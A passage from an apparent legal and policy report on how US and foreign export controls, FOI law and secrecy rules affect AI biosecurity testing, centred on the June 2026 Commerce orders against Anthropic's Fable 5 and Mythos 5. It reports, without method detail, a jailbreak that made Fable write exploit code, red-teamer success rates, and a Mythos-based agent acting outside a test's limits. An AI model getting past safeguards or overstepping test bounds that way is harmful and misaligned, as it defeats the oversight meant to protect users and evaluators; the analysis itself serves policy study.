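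Some people told AP that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. It might also make intelligence easier to use in tests. But critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, and outside scientists can't learn from unpublished test results.

### Why developers worry about freedom-of-information requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act, almost anyone, including a competitor or a foreign citizen, can request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A developer's file at CAISI might include prompts that defeated its safeguards, graded answers about pathogens, and details of an unreleased model.

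Lehane asked the White House science office to exempt sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily give to CAISI and its partner agencies, arguing that this would encourage companies to cooperate. He also wants CAISI to be the government's single "front door" for developers and to have a role in bringing intelligence into its work, which would put even more sensitive material in one place.

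Existing exemptions protect much of this material. Agencies can withhold classified records and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The June 2026 order provides for confidentiality terms, which should help a developer meet this test.

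These exemptions still leave gaps. The commercial exemption may not cover a report that CAISI writes from its own tests, because CAISI didn't obtain that information from a company. A university scientist's unpublished measurements may not be commercial at all. Agencies also have no general exemption for information just because it is dangerous. They used to withhold some of it under an exemption for internal personnel rules, but the Supreme Court rejected that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about where the Navy stored explosives. Officials could sometimes classify a report instead, but then the developer's engineers couldn't read it without security clearances.

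Congress has filled similar gaps before. Federal laboratories can withhold commercially valuable results of some joint research with companies for up to five years. A 2002 law also exempts information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. Lehane's full request would probably need a similar law, since the White House can't create an exemption by itself.

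A broad exemption would also hide results that embarrass a company or the government. If a developer released a model after CAISI had found its filters weak, the public might be able to find out only through a records request, especially now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. A narrower exemption could cover dangerous answers and working methods for defeating safeguards, but leave scores and conclusions open to requests.

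No exemption would protect the files from theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. A developer can limit the damage from a leak or a release by sending CAISI its conclusions first, and the dangerous details only when a tester needs them.

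## Are a model and its answers themselves exports?

When a US developer's model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the answer is probably an export and the developer is probably the exporter, though neither BIS nor DDTC has confirmed this. Merely letting a foreign person use a model is probably not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view and required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used two of its models. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and no court seems to have decided whether the requirement was lawful.

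### When an answer is an export

Suppose a user in São Paulo asks an American company's chatbot about a listed virus, and the reply includes an unpublished production step that falls under entry 1E001. The company would have needed a licence for an employee to email her that step. Just Security argues that the chatbot's reply also needs a licence, because the EAR and the ITAR classify information by its content, regardless of who or what wrote it.

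Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. The user in São Paulo is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that built the model and offers it. This seems right for a company that runs its own model, because the know-how comes from the model and the company decides what the model refuses and who may open an account. The company could object that it never saw the reply and resembles a firm renting out computers, whose customers are responsible for what they produce, but those customers bring their own know-how. Just Security's conclusion fits less well if the user has downloaded the model, because a reply generated on her own computer was never in the United States.

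The developer might also argue that its chatbot's replies are "published" because anyone can use the chatbot. But each reply goes to one person, and a consultant who advertises to everybody doesn't publish the advice she gives each client. The argument is stronger when the model gives the same answer to anyone who asks, since the public can then get the information fairly easily. It fails for an unreleased or helpful-only model, because only the developer's staff and chosen testers can use it.

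Some users obtain controlled answers by *jailbreaking* the model, or getting past its safeguards with unusual prompts. According to Just Security, a jailbreak wouldn't automatically excuse the developer, because civil liability is strict. Criminal liability is much less likely, since a company that tried to block the answer hardly broke the law wilfully. The developer has a weaker excuse if it asked a foreign red-teamer to jailbreak the model. If she obtains controlled information, the developer may need a licence to show it to her.

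The developer is responsible only for controlled answers that the model actually gives, not for those it could give. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

This doesn't make compliance much easier. To know whether a reply needs a licence, the developer has to classify its content and know the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Just Security notes that a reply might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Refusing every question in the fields that export controls cover would make the model far less useful to engineers and students, because those fields include much of aerospace, computing and advanced manufacturing.

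Biology is easier in one respect, because developers already filter many dangerous questions about pathogens. But they designed those filters to prevent weapons, and the Commerce list also covers some ordinary production know-how. Developers might reasonably let a vaccine researcher get an answer that a lawyer would classify under 1E001.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute's test is still the best public evidence that models produce controlled information. In the test, publicly available models from all four US developers answered plain questions, without jailbreaks, with what was probably ITAR technical data. If the institute and its expert classified the answers correctly, and foreign users asked similar questions, the companies may have made unauthorised exports without knowing it.

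The institute calls the test a proof of concept. Just Security's account doesn't give the number of questions or the share of replies that contained technical data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Nobody built the items to check whether the instructions worked, and a wrong instruction may not be technical data. The institute and its expert made the classifications, and DDTC hasn't ruled on them. The evidence is weaker still for biology, because the institute keeps its categories secret and didn't report on the Commerce Department's list.

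A determined user would probably get more controlled information than the testers did. Just Security cites research in which professional red-teamers got past models' defences more than 70% of the time. Developers have since released more capable models and stronger filters, so repeating the test could produce more such information or less.

### Foreign staff and unreleased models

A developer's staff often use models before the company has added all the safeguards, and these models may be more capable than any on sale. If a Canadian employee in San Francisco gets ITAR technical data from one, Just Security considers that a possible deemed export, just as if a colleague had shown her the data.

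A biological evaluation is more likely than ordinary office use to produce such an answer, because its purpose is to draw out dangerous answers. However, the developer knows who its employees are and can record everything they ask, which it can't do as reliably with the public. Just Security therefore describes technology control plans as a workable solution for internal models.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

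Commerce went further in June 2026 by controlling the use of models regardless of their answers. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, according to a company statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter was signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).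 The requirement expressly covered deemed exports.

This was an *is-informed letter*, in which Commerce privately tells one company that specified exports now need a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign person.

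A Mayer Brown article on Mondaq sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited, neither of which concerns biological weapons. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted in teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said Commerce had never used that power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

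Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune just after midnight that the company had done this late on Friday, so Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) is probably wrong to date it a day after the order. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

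The trigger was Amazon researchers' discovery of a way past Fable's safeguards, which made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. That is a strong point if correct, but it comes from the company whose product was at stake.

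It is also unclear how carefully the government assessed the risk. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the models, and he named CAISI as the office that does such evaluations (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the letter didn't need approval from other departments, unlike licences, which often do. teiss quoted a source close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

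### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes Lutnick as calling the organisations "trusted partners". Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

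The second letter left the restrictions on Fable in place. Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable, which had more, still required a licence. Restricting Fable makes some sense if officials worried mainly about its large public audience, but little sense for the staff who had to repair its safeguards.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also flags harmless coding requests more often. SC Media UK instead links Fable's return to a new system for verifying nationality. Anthropic doesn't mention such a system and says Fable became available to users globally, so there was no obvious nationality rule left to enforce. However, HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed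 its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. Anthropic may have been preparing for another order.

Anthropic, Chatham House, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) all report that Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. S&P Global describes the restrictions as only "partially reversed", perhaps because Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations.

### Can access alone be an export?

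A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and someone who has them can run a copy of the model. Sending the weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. When a user instead types a question into a website, the weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only text.

BIS has treated similar services as outside its control. A Mayer Brown article on Mondaq cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

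Commerce's best reply is probably based on *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the model may eventually give away what its weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the EAR's deemed-export rule covers only the source code. BIS has also said that potential access isn't a release.

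Commerce could argue instead that the models' answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition arguably covers answers that help with cyberattacks. Three days after the order arrived, he found its legal basis at least plausible. But the letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help somebody make. A ban on all use would also apply to a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein accepts that such a ban needs the further justification that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

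The military-intelligence ground is also a poor fit, since it concerns only certain countries and the order covered all countries. On balance, the critics have the better reading of the EAR. The emerging-technology power is harder to judge because nobody had used it before, but it is also a power over exports, so Commerce would still have to show that access is an export.

Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June after its staff in Canada lost access to the models. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Anthropic chose to negotiate. A company that thinks such a letter is unlawful still has a strong reason to obey it first, because it faces penalties if it is wrong about the law.

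### What the letters meant for testers

Hacking prompted the order, but the order restricted use of both models for any purpose, including biological testing. A British virologist needed a licence to question either model, even about material that any student may read.

Anthropic's description of the order mentions "foreign nationals", but the letter used the legal term "foreign person", which doesn't include green-card holders, so they could continue to test the models while colleagues on work visas had to stop. The letter didn't cover test questions or marking schemes. It probably didn't cover transcripts either, unless they contained controlled information, so a Canadian could still have graded answers that an American colleague obtained.

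| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's foreign staff | Foreign outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models |
| 26 to 30 June | No licence for Mythos 5; licence needed for Fable 5 | Licence needed for both, except for Mythos 5 if the annex covered them |
| From 30 June | The letters no longer required a licence | The letters no longer required a licence, but Anthropic coordinated access to Mythos 5 with the government |

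Applying for a licence would have helped few of them, because BIS's average decision time in 2023 was about twice as long as the whole episode. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government. Anthropic fixed the weakness within that period but hasn't said how many foreign staff it had to exclude or whether their absence slowed the work.

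UK AISI had already tested both models when the order arrived. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because AISI is a foreign government body, Anthropic then needed a licence before AISI could use the models again. The second letter probably didn't help AISI, because Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American.

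By late July, UK AISI was using Mythos 5 again. It reports that 43 of the 122 test runs it reviewed involved the model, and that an agent based on the model acted outside the limits of a test between 25 and 28 July. No public statement seems to identify the legal basis for this access. The simplest explanation is that UK AISI didn't need a licence, because Commerce had lifted the requirement on 30 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for foreign partners, so officials may also have agreed informally. If S&P Global is right that some restriction survived, UK AISI would have needed a licence or an exemption, but no other account mentions one.

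Ending the licence requirement didn't guarantee access to later models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access. The June letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1 even if it had still been in force.

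Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani outlet's summary of a Financial Times report. Nobody confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment. A request later that month is better documented. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their 22 September models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy may only determine who tests first. But a delay of a few weeks can still mean that a foreign tester gets a model after the public does.

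### The control on weights, and what remains

The government's only published control on AI models covered their weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly limited exports of advanced chips. It also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce list, covering the weights of advanced models that developers keep private. According to the National Law Review, exporters needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and could expect a refusal for destinations outside a short list of allies. The entry also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre relied on American chips.

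This control would hardly have affected most outside evaluators, because they question a model on the developer's servers. It would have mattered to a foreign organization that wanted its own copy of the model, for example to ask secret test questions on its own computers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months after BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, though some accounts treat that announcement as the rule's end. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that the decision not to enforce the rule was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's regulations on 19 November.

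BIS's November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Despite its title, it doesn't restrict people who put questions to a model. Because the restriction applies through the chips and data centres, the rule doesn't settle whether access to a model is an export.

Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both hold that weights are still "technology", and letting a foreign employee handle them is probably a release. If no entry on the control list covers the weights, the release normally needs no licence unless BIS sends a letter requiring one or a rule on prohibited uses applies. Controlled information in a model's answers stays controlled even if the rules on weights change.

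BIS can still send is-informed letters. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order. For biology, BIS could use its power to require licences for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, instead of relying on the military-intelligence rule. Such a letter would fit biological risks better than the June letter fitted hacking, but BIS would still have to explain why using a model counts as an export.

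The Mayer Brown article suggests a more public method, using 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce list. BIS could use it to state which technical features make a model subject to export controls, and apply the same test to every developer. Foreign testers would then at least know before an evaluation whether they needed a licence.

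## How do the rules differ outside the United States?

Britain, the European Union and Australia control nearly the same biological know-how as the United States, because they all build on the Australia Group's lists. The rules differ mainly on whether sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the country counts as an export. It does in Australia, usually doesn't in Britain and the EU, and probably does in China for some technology. A test that crosses a border can fall under two countries' laws, and permission from one government doesn't replace permission from the other.

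### Treaty duties and shared lists

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds the states that joined it, and they apply it to companies through their own laws. In Article III, these states promise not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any State" to make or acquire biological weapons (quoted in Brockmann and Héau, 2025, *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*). In Article X, they promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful purposes. The convention gives no test for telling a forbidden transfer from an encouraged one, so each government has had to decide for itself. Some governments think others are too restrictive, and in 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that criticised undue restrictions on exports for peaceful purposes.

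Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bans helping states acquire biological weapons, while UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, addresses terrorists and other private groups. The resolution obliges every UN member to outlaw these groups' work on biological weapons and to run effective export controls on technology as well as materials. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes the resolution as adding legal force to the convention, and the Australia Group's lists and guidelines as providing the practical detail.

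The Australia Group has no treaty. Its members agree on what to control, but each decides its own licence applications. In 2002 they agreed to control intangible transfers, which Brockmann and Héau describe as non-physical ones, such as emails or files in the cloud. The technology they control includes technical assistance as well as documents, so spoken advice can qualify. The group's lists exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. They leave each member to decide whether a conversation with a foreigner within its own borders counts as a transfer.

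### The comparison

| | Information controlled | Sharing with a foreigner inside the country | Public information and research | Suspected weapons use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Unpublished know-how for developing or producing listed agents; military technology | Not an export | Exempt if already public, or if the research has no specific practical aim | Licence needed even for unlisted technology, and for some sharing within Britain |
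| European Union | The same dual-use know-how; member states control military technology themselves | Not an export, but a special rule covers help given to visitors | As in Britain | Licence needed if officials warn the exporter; an exporter who knows must report it |
| Australia | Much the same know-how, on one list with military technology | Needs a permit, with exemptions for many allies | Exempt if already public, or if the research is meant for publication or ordinarily published | A separate law bans unlicensed goods and services for weapons programmes |
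| China | A dual-use list and a separate catalogue of technologies | Probably counts under the dual-use law | The draft AI entries exempt public technology | Licence needed if the exporter knows, should know or has received a warning |

Britain's Export Control Order 2008 covers military technology and some dual-use items. The main British dual-use list comes from an EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, and the EU has since replaced its own version with Regulation 2021/821. Both lists use the same entry numbers as the US Commerce list, so a production step classified under 1E001 in the United States will usually be classified the same way in Britain and the EU. A developer can therefore reuse much of its US classification work, but a US licence does not carry over.

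### Telling a foreigner at home

British export rules depend on where the information goes. If a virologist in San Francisco shows that production step to a Brazilian colleague on a temporary visa, it counts as an export to Brazil. In London it normally wouldn't, but emailing the step to a British colleague on holiday in Brazil would be an export.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers to get clearance from the Foreign Office before they start work in sensitive subjects, although nationals of close allies are exempt. The clearance covers a person and a field of research, so nobody has to apply again for each document. But the scheme is aimed mainly at universities and research institutes, and a company that hires a freelance grader may never encounter it.

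The EU also looks at where the information goes, but it has an additional rule for *technical assistance*, which Regulation 2021/821 defines broadly enough to include advice, training and spoken help. The rule covers assistance from the EU to another country, and assistance to a resident of another country who is temporarily in the EU. For example, it covers helping a Brazilian on a short visit to Paris but not one who lives there. The visitor's host needs permission only if officials have warned the host that the work may serve a biological weapon or another prohibited use. A host who already knows this must tell the authorities. The rule doesn't apply to assistance for residents of the United States, Britain, Australia and a few other allies.

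Walker-Munro (2024), in *A missed opportunity*, explains that Australia's Parliament amended the Defence Trade Controls Act in 2024 to make its system "comparable" to the American ITAR, as the AUKUS defence partnership required. The new section 10A makes it an offence to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The amendments exempt Britain and the United States, and the defence minister can add other countries to the exemption. A Sydney laboratory would therefore normally need a permit to share listed technology with a Brazilian but not with an American.

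The Australian exemption seems broader than the American exemption for Australia, because the American one excludes controlled information about biological agents. An Australian expert may be able to send a US developer her notes on a military biological agent freely, but the developer needs DDTC's permission to send its own notes to her.

The practical effect of the new offence is hard to judge. Walker-Munro could not establish from public information whether the responsible office had ever prosecuted anybody for breaking Australian export controls. He also points out that a foreign student could lawfully do controlled research in Australia and then take the knowledge home in her head, possibly without committing any of the new offences, depending on the circumstances.

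China's Export Control Law of 2020 applies when anyone transfers controlled items out of the country, and when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreign organisations or individuals. The law doesn't expressly require the foreign recipient to be abroad. In a 2025 notice on rare-earth technology, which it later suspended, the Commerce Ministry expressly included sharing inside China. A Chinese laboratory would be sensible to assume that the law also covers sharing technology on the biological part of the dual-use list with foreigners inside China.

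### What counts as basic research

The American exemption for research depends mainly on whether scientists are free to publish the results. The British and EU exemptions look similar but cover research only if it isn't aimed mainly at a specific practical goal. Measuring whether a model can help somebody make a weapon has an obvious practical goal, so most evaluation work wouldn't qualify, even if the evaluator planned to publish everything.

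Britain and the EU also exempt information that is already public, but that doesn't clearly cover a paper on its way to publication. The EAR exempts a draft that its author means to publish. In 2012 the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, get an export licence before he sent an American journal his bird flu paper, one of the two papers that the US biosecurity board had reviewed. Fouchier got the licence but challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that he had needed the licence because the paper wasn't yet public and the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the question unresolved.

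Australia now has a test closer to the American one. Under the 2024 amendment, which Walker-Munro quotes, exempt research can be "basic or applied", but the results must be "intended for public disclosure" or of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish. Walker-Munro finds this hard to apply to commercial secrets. He argues that a scientist who withholds results to protect a patentable material keeps the exemption, but also that research never meant for disclosure doesn't qualify. Which claim is right probably depends on whether "ordinarily" refers to the scientist's project or to her field.

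For biological testing, the more important condition is that there is no restriction on disclosure, "however imposed", for purposes connected with the security of Australia or any foreign country. A contract that forbids a Sydney virologist to publish dangerous answers could easily be such a restriction. She would then lose the exemption because she had been careful. The EAR produces the same awkward result. Walker-Munro worries that a restriction imposed by China on joint research in Hong Kong would also count. By the same reasoning, a restriction imposed by the United States would count too.

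### When somebody suspects a weapon

All four jurisdictions have a rule for technology that isn't on any list but may be going to a weapons programme. The British rule applies to an exporter who knows of such a use, suspects it, or has been warned of it by the government. It can also cover a conversation between two people in London if the technology may be used for a weapon abroad. The EU's basic rule requires knowledge or a warning, but member states may extend it to suspicion.

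Walker-Munro criticises the Australian Act for having no American-style list of banned foreign recipients. But a separate 1995 law forbids people to supply goods or services without permission if they believe or reasonably suspect that these will help a programme to build weapons of mass destruction. Chinese law requires a licence to export unlisted items when the exporter knows, or should know, of a risk that somebody will use them in such weapons.

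A good-faith tester normally has no reason to suspect anyone, but the British and Australian rules can apply without actual knowledge. If a participant in an uplift trial starts asking questions that don't fit the study, the organisers would be wise to stop answering, even if they aren't yet sure what the participant wants.

### China's draft list and the duty already in force

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published Announcement No. 48, which contains a binding rule and a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 40, 23 are in AI and five are in biomedicine. Comments were due by 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which appeared online on 3 December, still treats the list as a draft.

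The binding rule, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), is that exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before exporting since the day of the announcement. Registration is a filing, not an approval. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no such duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that the Chinese government wants data before it decides what to license.

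One draft biomedical entry, directly relevant to weapons, covers "gain-of-function genetic modification" and related technologies for pathogens, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Gain-of-function work gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Exports would be prohibited, with no licence available. The ministry says such technology directly affects human health and national biosecurity, in a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The draft has easier routes for public-health emergencies and joint research, but only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. If the entry becomes law as drafted, a Chinese scientist couldn't send this kind of know-how to a foreign AI developer, even to help it build a filter.

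In the meantime she might have to register, though that is also unclear. Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or give a foreigner control of its owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Emailing comments on a model's answer doesn't clearly fit any of these cases, and Akin considers the scope of the duty to register unsettled.

The AI entries would restrict exports of the weights and source code of very large models. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, it had at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), or it ranked in the world's top ten on certain tests. Foreigners could still use these models through a website or app. The Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that the rules depend on whether restricted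 technology moves from China to another country, and that answering foreign users' requests doesn't count as such a move.

This is close to what American critics said about the June letter to Anthropic, and it would suit outside evaluators. A British tester could question a restricted Chinese model over the internet without anybody needing an export licence for the model. The controls would apply if she wanted a private copy of the weights for her own secure computers. Models whose weights are already public would be exempt, including many leading Chinese models. However, the spokesperson addressed only the export of the model, not replies from it that contain banned pathogen technology.

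A laboratory also has to check China's dual-use controls, which Akin notes are legally separate from the catalogue. The regulation that sets them, in force since December 2024, covers technology and services as well as goods, according to CISTEC's *中国両用品目輸出管理条例に関する国務院プレスリリース及び商務部談話* (2024). 商务部 科技部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), which last revised the catalogue, states that dual-use technologies fall under export control.

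### What the EU's AI rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to reduce any severe risks. Its preamble mentions biological weapons. The Act applies to American developers who offer their models in the EU. It also requires EU and national officials to protect the confidential and classified information they receive. It does not appear to permit an export that another law forbids, or to excuse a developer who can't get a licence in time.

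The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for developers to test for biological risks and, in most cases, to bring in independent outside evaluators. They can go without outside evaluators if they search early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. A developer might argue that a slow export licence prevented it from appointing an evaluator, though the chapter doesn't seem to mention export licences.

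Developers who sign the EU's AI code of practice agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety reports without redactions, unless national-security laws that apply to them require some. An American company could plausibly treat the ITAR as such a law, since sending technical data to Brussels is an export. The AI Office would then get a report without the passages that show most clearly what the model can do.

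### A British finding for an American developer

OpenAI said in 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards, so transfers like the following are already routine. Suppose a biologist at UK AISI is testing an American model from London, and the developer has sent her some of its own questions and reference answers. US export law governs those files, and it may also govern her access to the model if the US government intervenes, as it did with Mythos 5.

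The model gives her a partly wrong account of how to produce a listed virus. If the reply contains controlled technology, the developer has probably exported it to Britain, but that export needs no licence for most listed viruses. Once she saves the reply, she relies on the reasonable-excuse defence in British terrorism law.

Suppose a UK AISI employee in London shows a transcript to a Brazilian colleague in the same office. British law doesn't treat this as an export. But US controls still apply to American technology in London, so if the transcript contains any, showing it to him may count as a transfer to Brazil. UK AISI would need to know whether an American licence or the rule for regular employees covers him.

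Then she uses her own unpublished work to correct the model's mistake, and another colleague adds a detail from a secret intelligence report. Both are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. It sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for unauthorised disclosures in several fields, including defence, intelligence and information whose release would probably lead to a crime. A civil servant may disclose such information only as part of her official duties. She can send the correction if her manager approves. To share the intelligence detail, she needs the agreement of the agency that owns it, and the recipients need the right clearance. Britain often clears foreign nationals who have lived there for long enough, so a French biologist at UK AISI might be allowed to read the detail while most of the developer's engineers could not. She would probably cut it or ask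 the agency for a version she can share.

Emailing the rest to San Francisco is a transfer of technology under British export law. She may not need a licence, because she is acting for a government department and British statutes generally bind the government only expressly or by clear implication. A university scientist working for UK AISI under contract couldn't rely on that rule. But Britain has a standing authorisation for most dual-use technology going to the United States. It excludes listed pathogens, although its wording seems to cover know-how about them.

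When the email arrives, the correction also becomes subject to American law, even though a British official wrote it. The developer has to apply the deemed-export rules before showing it to foreign staff. If the finding had been about military modification, the developer would need DDTC's permission even to send the biologist's own text back to her with questions.

She could send the finding to CAISI instead and let American officials pass it on. That would be better for the intelligence detail, since the two governments have arrangements for exchanging secrets. Sending the rest that way could be worse, because US officials may classify information that a foreign government gives them in confidence, and engineers who could have read her email might then never see it.

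## How much do these limits harm testing and safeguards?

Nobody seems to have publicly identified a biological test that a developer cancelled, delayed or weakened because it needed an export licence. The claim that the rules do serious harm is based mainly on a plausible argument about how companies respond to delay, and on OpenAI's request for relief. The documented effects are narrower. Export law helped to shape one well-known public test, secrecy law has limited tests for nuclear risks, and in June 2026 an export order blocked foreign experts from accessing two models.

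### The argument that the rules backfire

Bloomfield and colleagues made the argument in December 2025 and covered the legal detail in a longer white paper. They begin by noting that few people can do this work and that many of them aren't American. One of their examples is a paper in *Science* by researchers at American, British and Swiss institutions, who found that AI could help dangerous orders get past DNA suppliers' screening and then helped fix the screening.

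If a developer needs a licence before foreign experts can see its test material, the wait can be longer than the test. A single round of testing might need several permissions, because the experts come from different countries and two agencies control different parts of the material. The company can test with Americans only, hold back its product while competitors release theirs, or share the material without permission and risk penalties. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that some companies will test less. Because a released model reaches users around the world at once, less testing could spread the weapons knowledge that the rules are meant to contain.

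The size of this effect depends on how often a test contains information that needs a licence. The experts Bloomfield and colleagues mention come from Canada, Britain and the EU, and under the EAR a developer can show citizens of those countries most controlled biological information without a licence. Another of their examples, a Canadian who designs prompts about making ricin, is a real problem, because ricin is one of the two toxins for which BIS requires a licence for every country. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the rule for allies may be enough for a company whose foreign staff come mainly from those countries.

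Most of the delay should therefore come from ITAR technical data, the two toxins, and staff from countries outside the Australia Group. There could be many such staff, since many AI engineers in the United States are Chinese citizens, and a developer may need one to repair a filter even if all its biologists are British.

Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that companies in countries without these hurdles can move faster. A British developer could show a controlled document to a foreign colleague in London without an export licence. But most leading developers are American and face the same rules as each other. Their main foreign rivals are in China, which has its own export controls.

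### What OpenAI asked the White House for

Five weeks before that article appeared, Lehane had asked the White House science office to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". He wanted the office to direct other departments to give AI companies exemptions, authorisations or clarifications, and he gave two examples.

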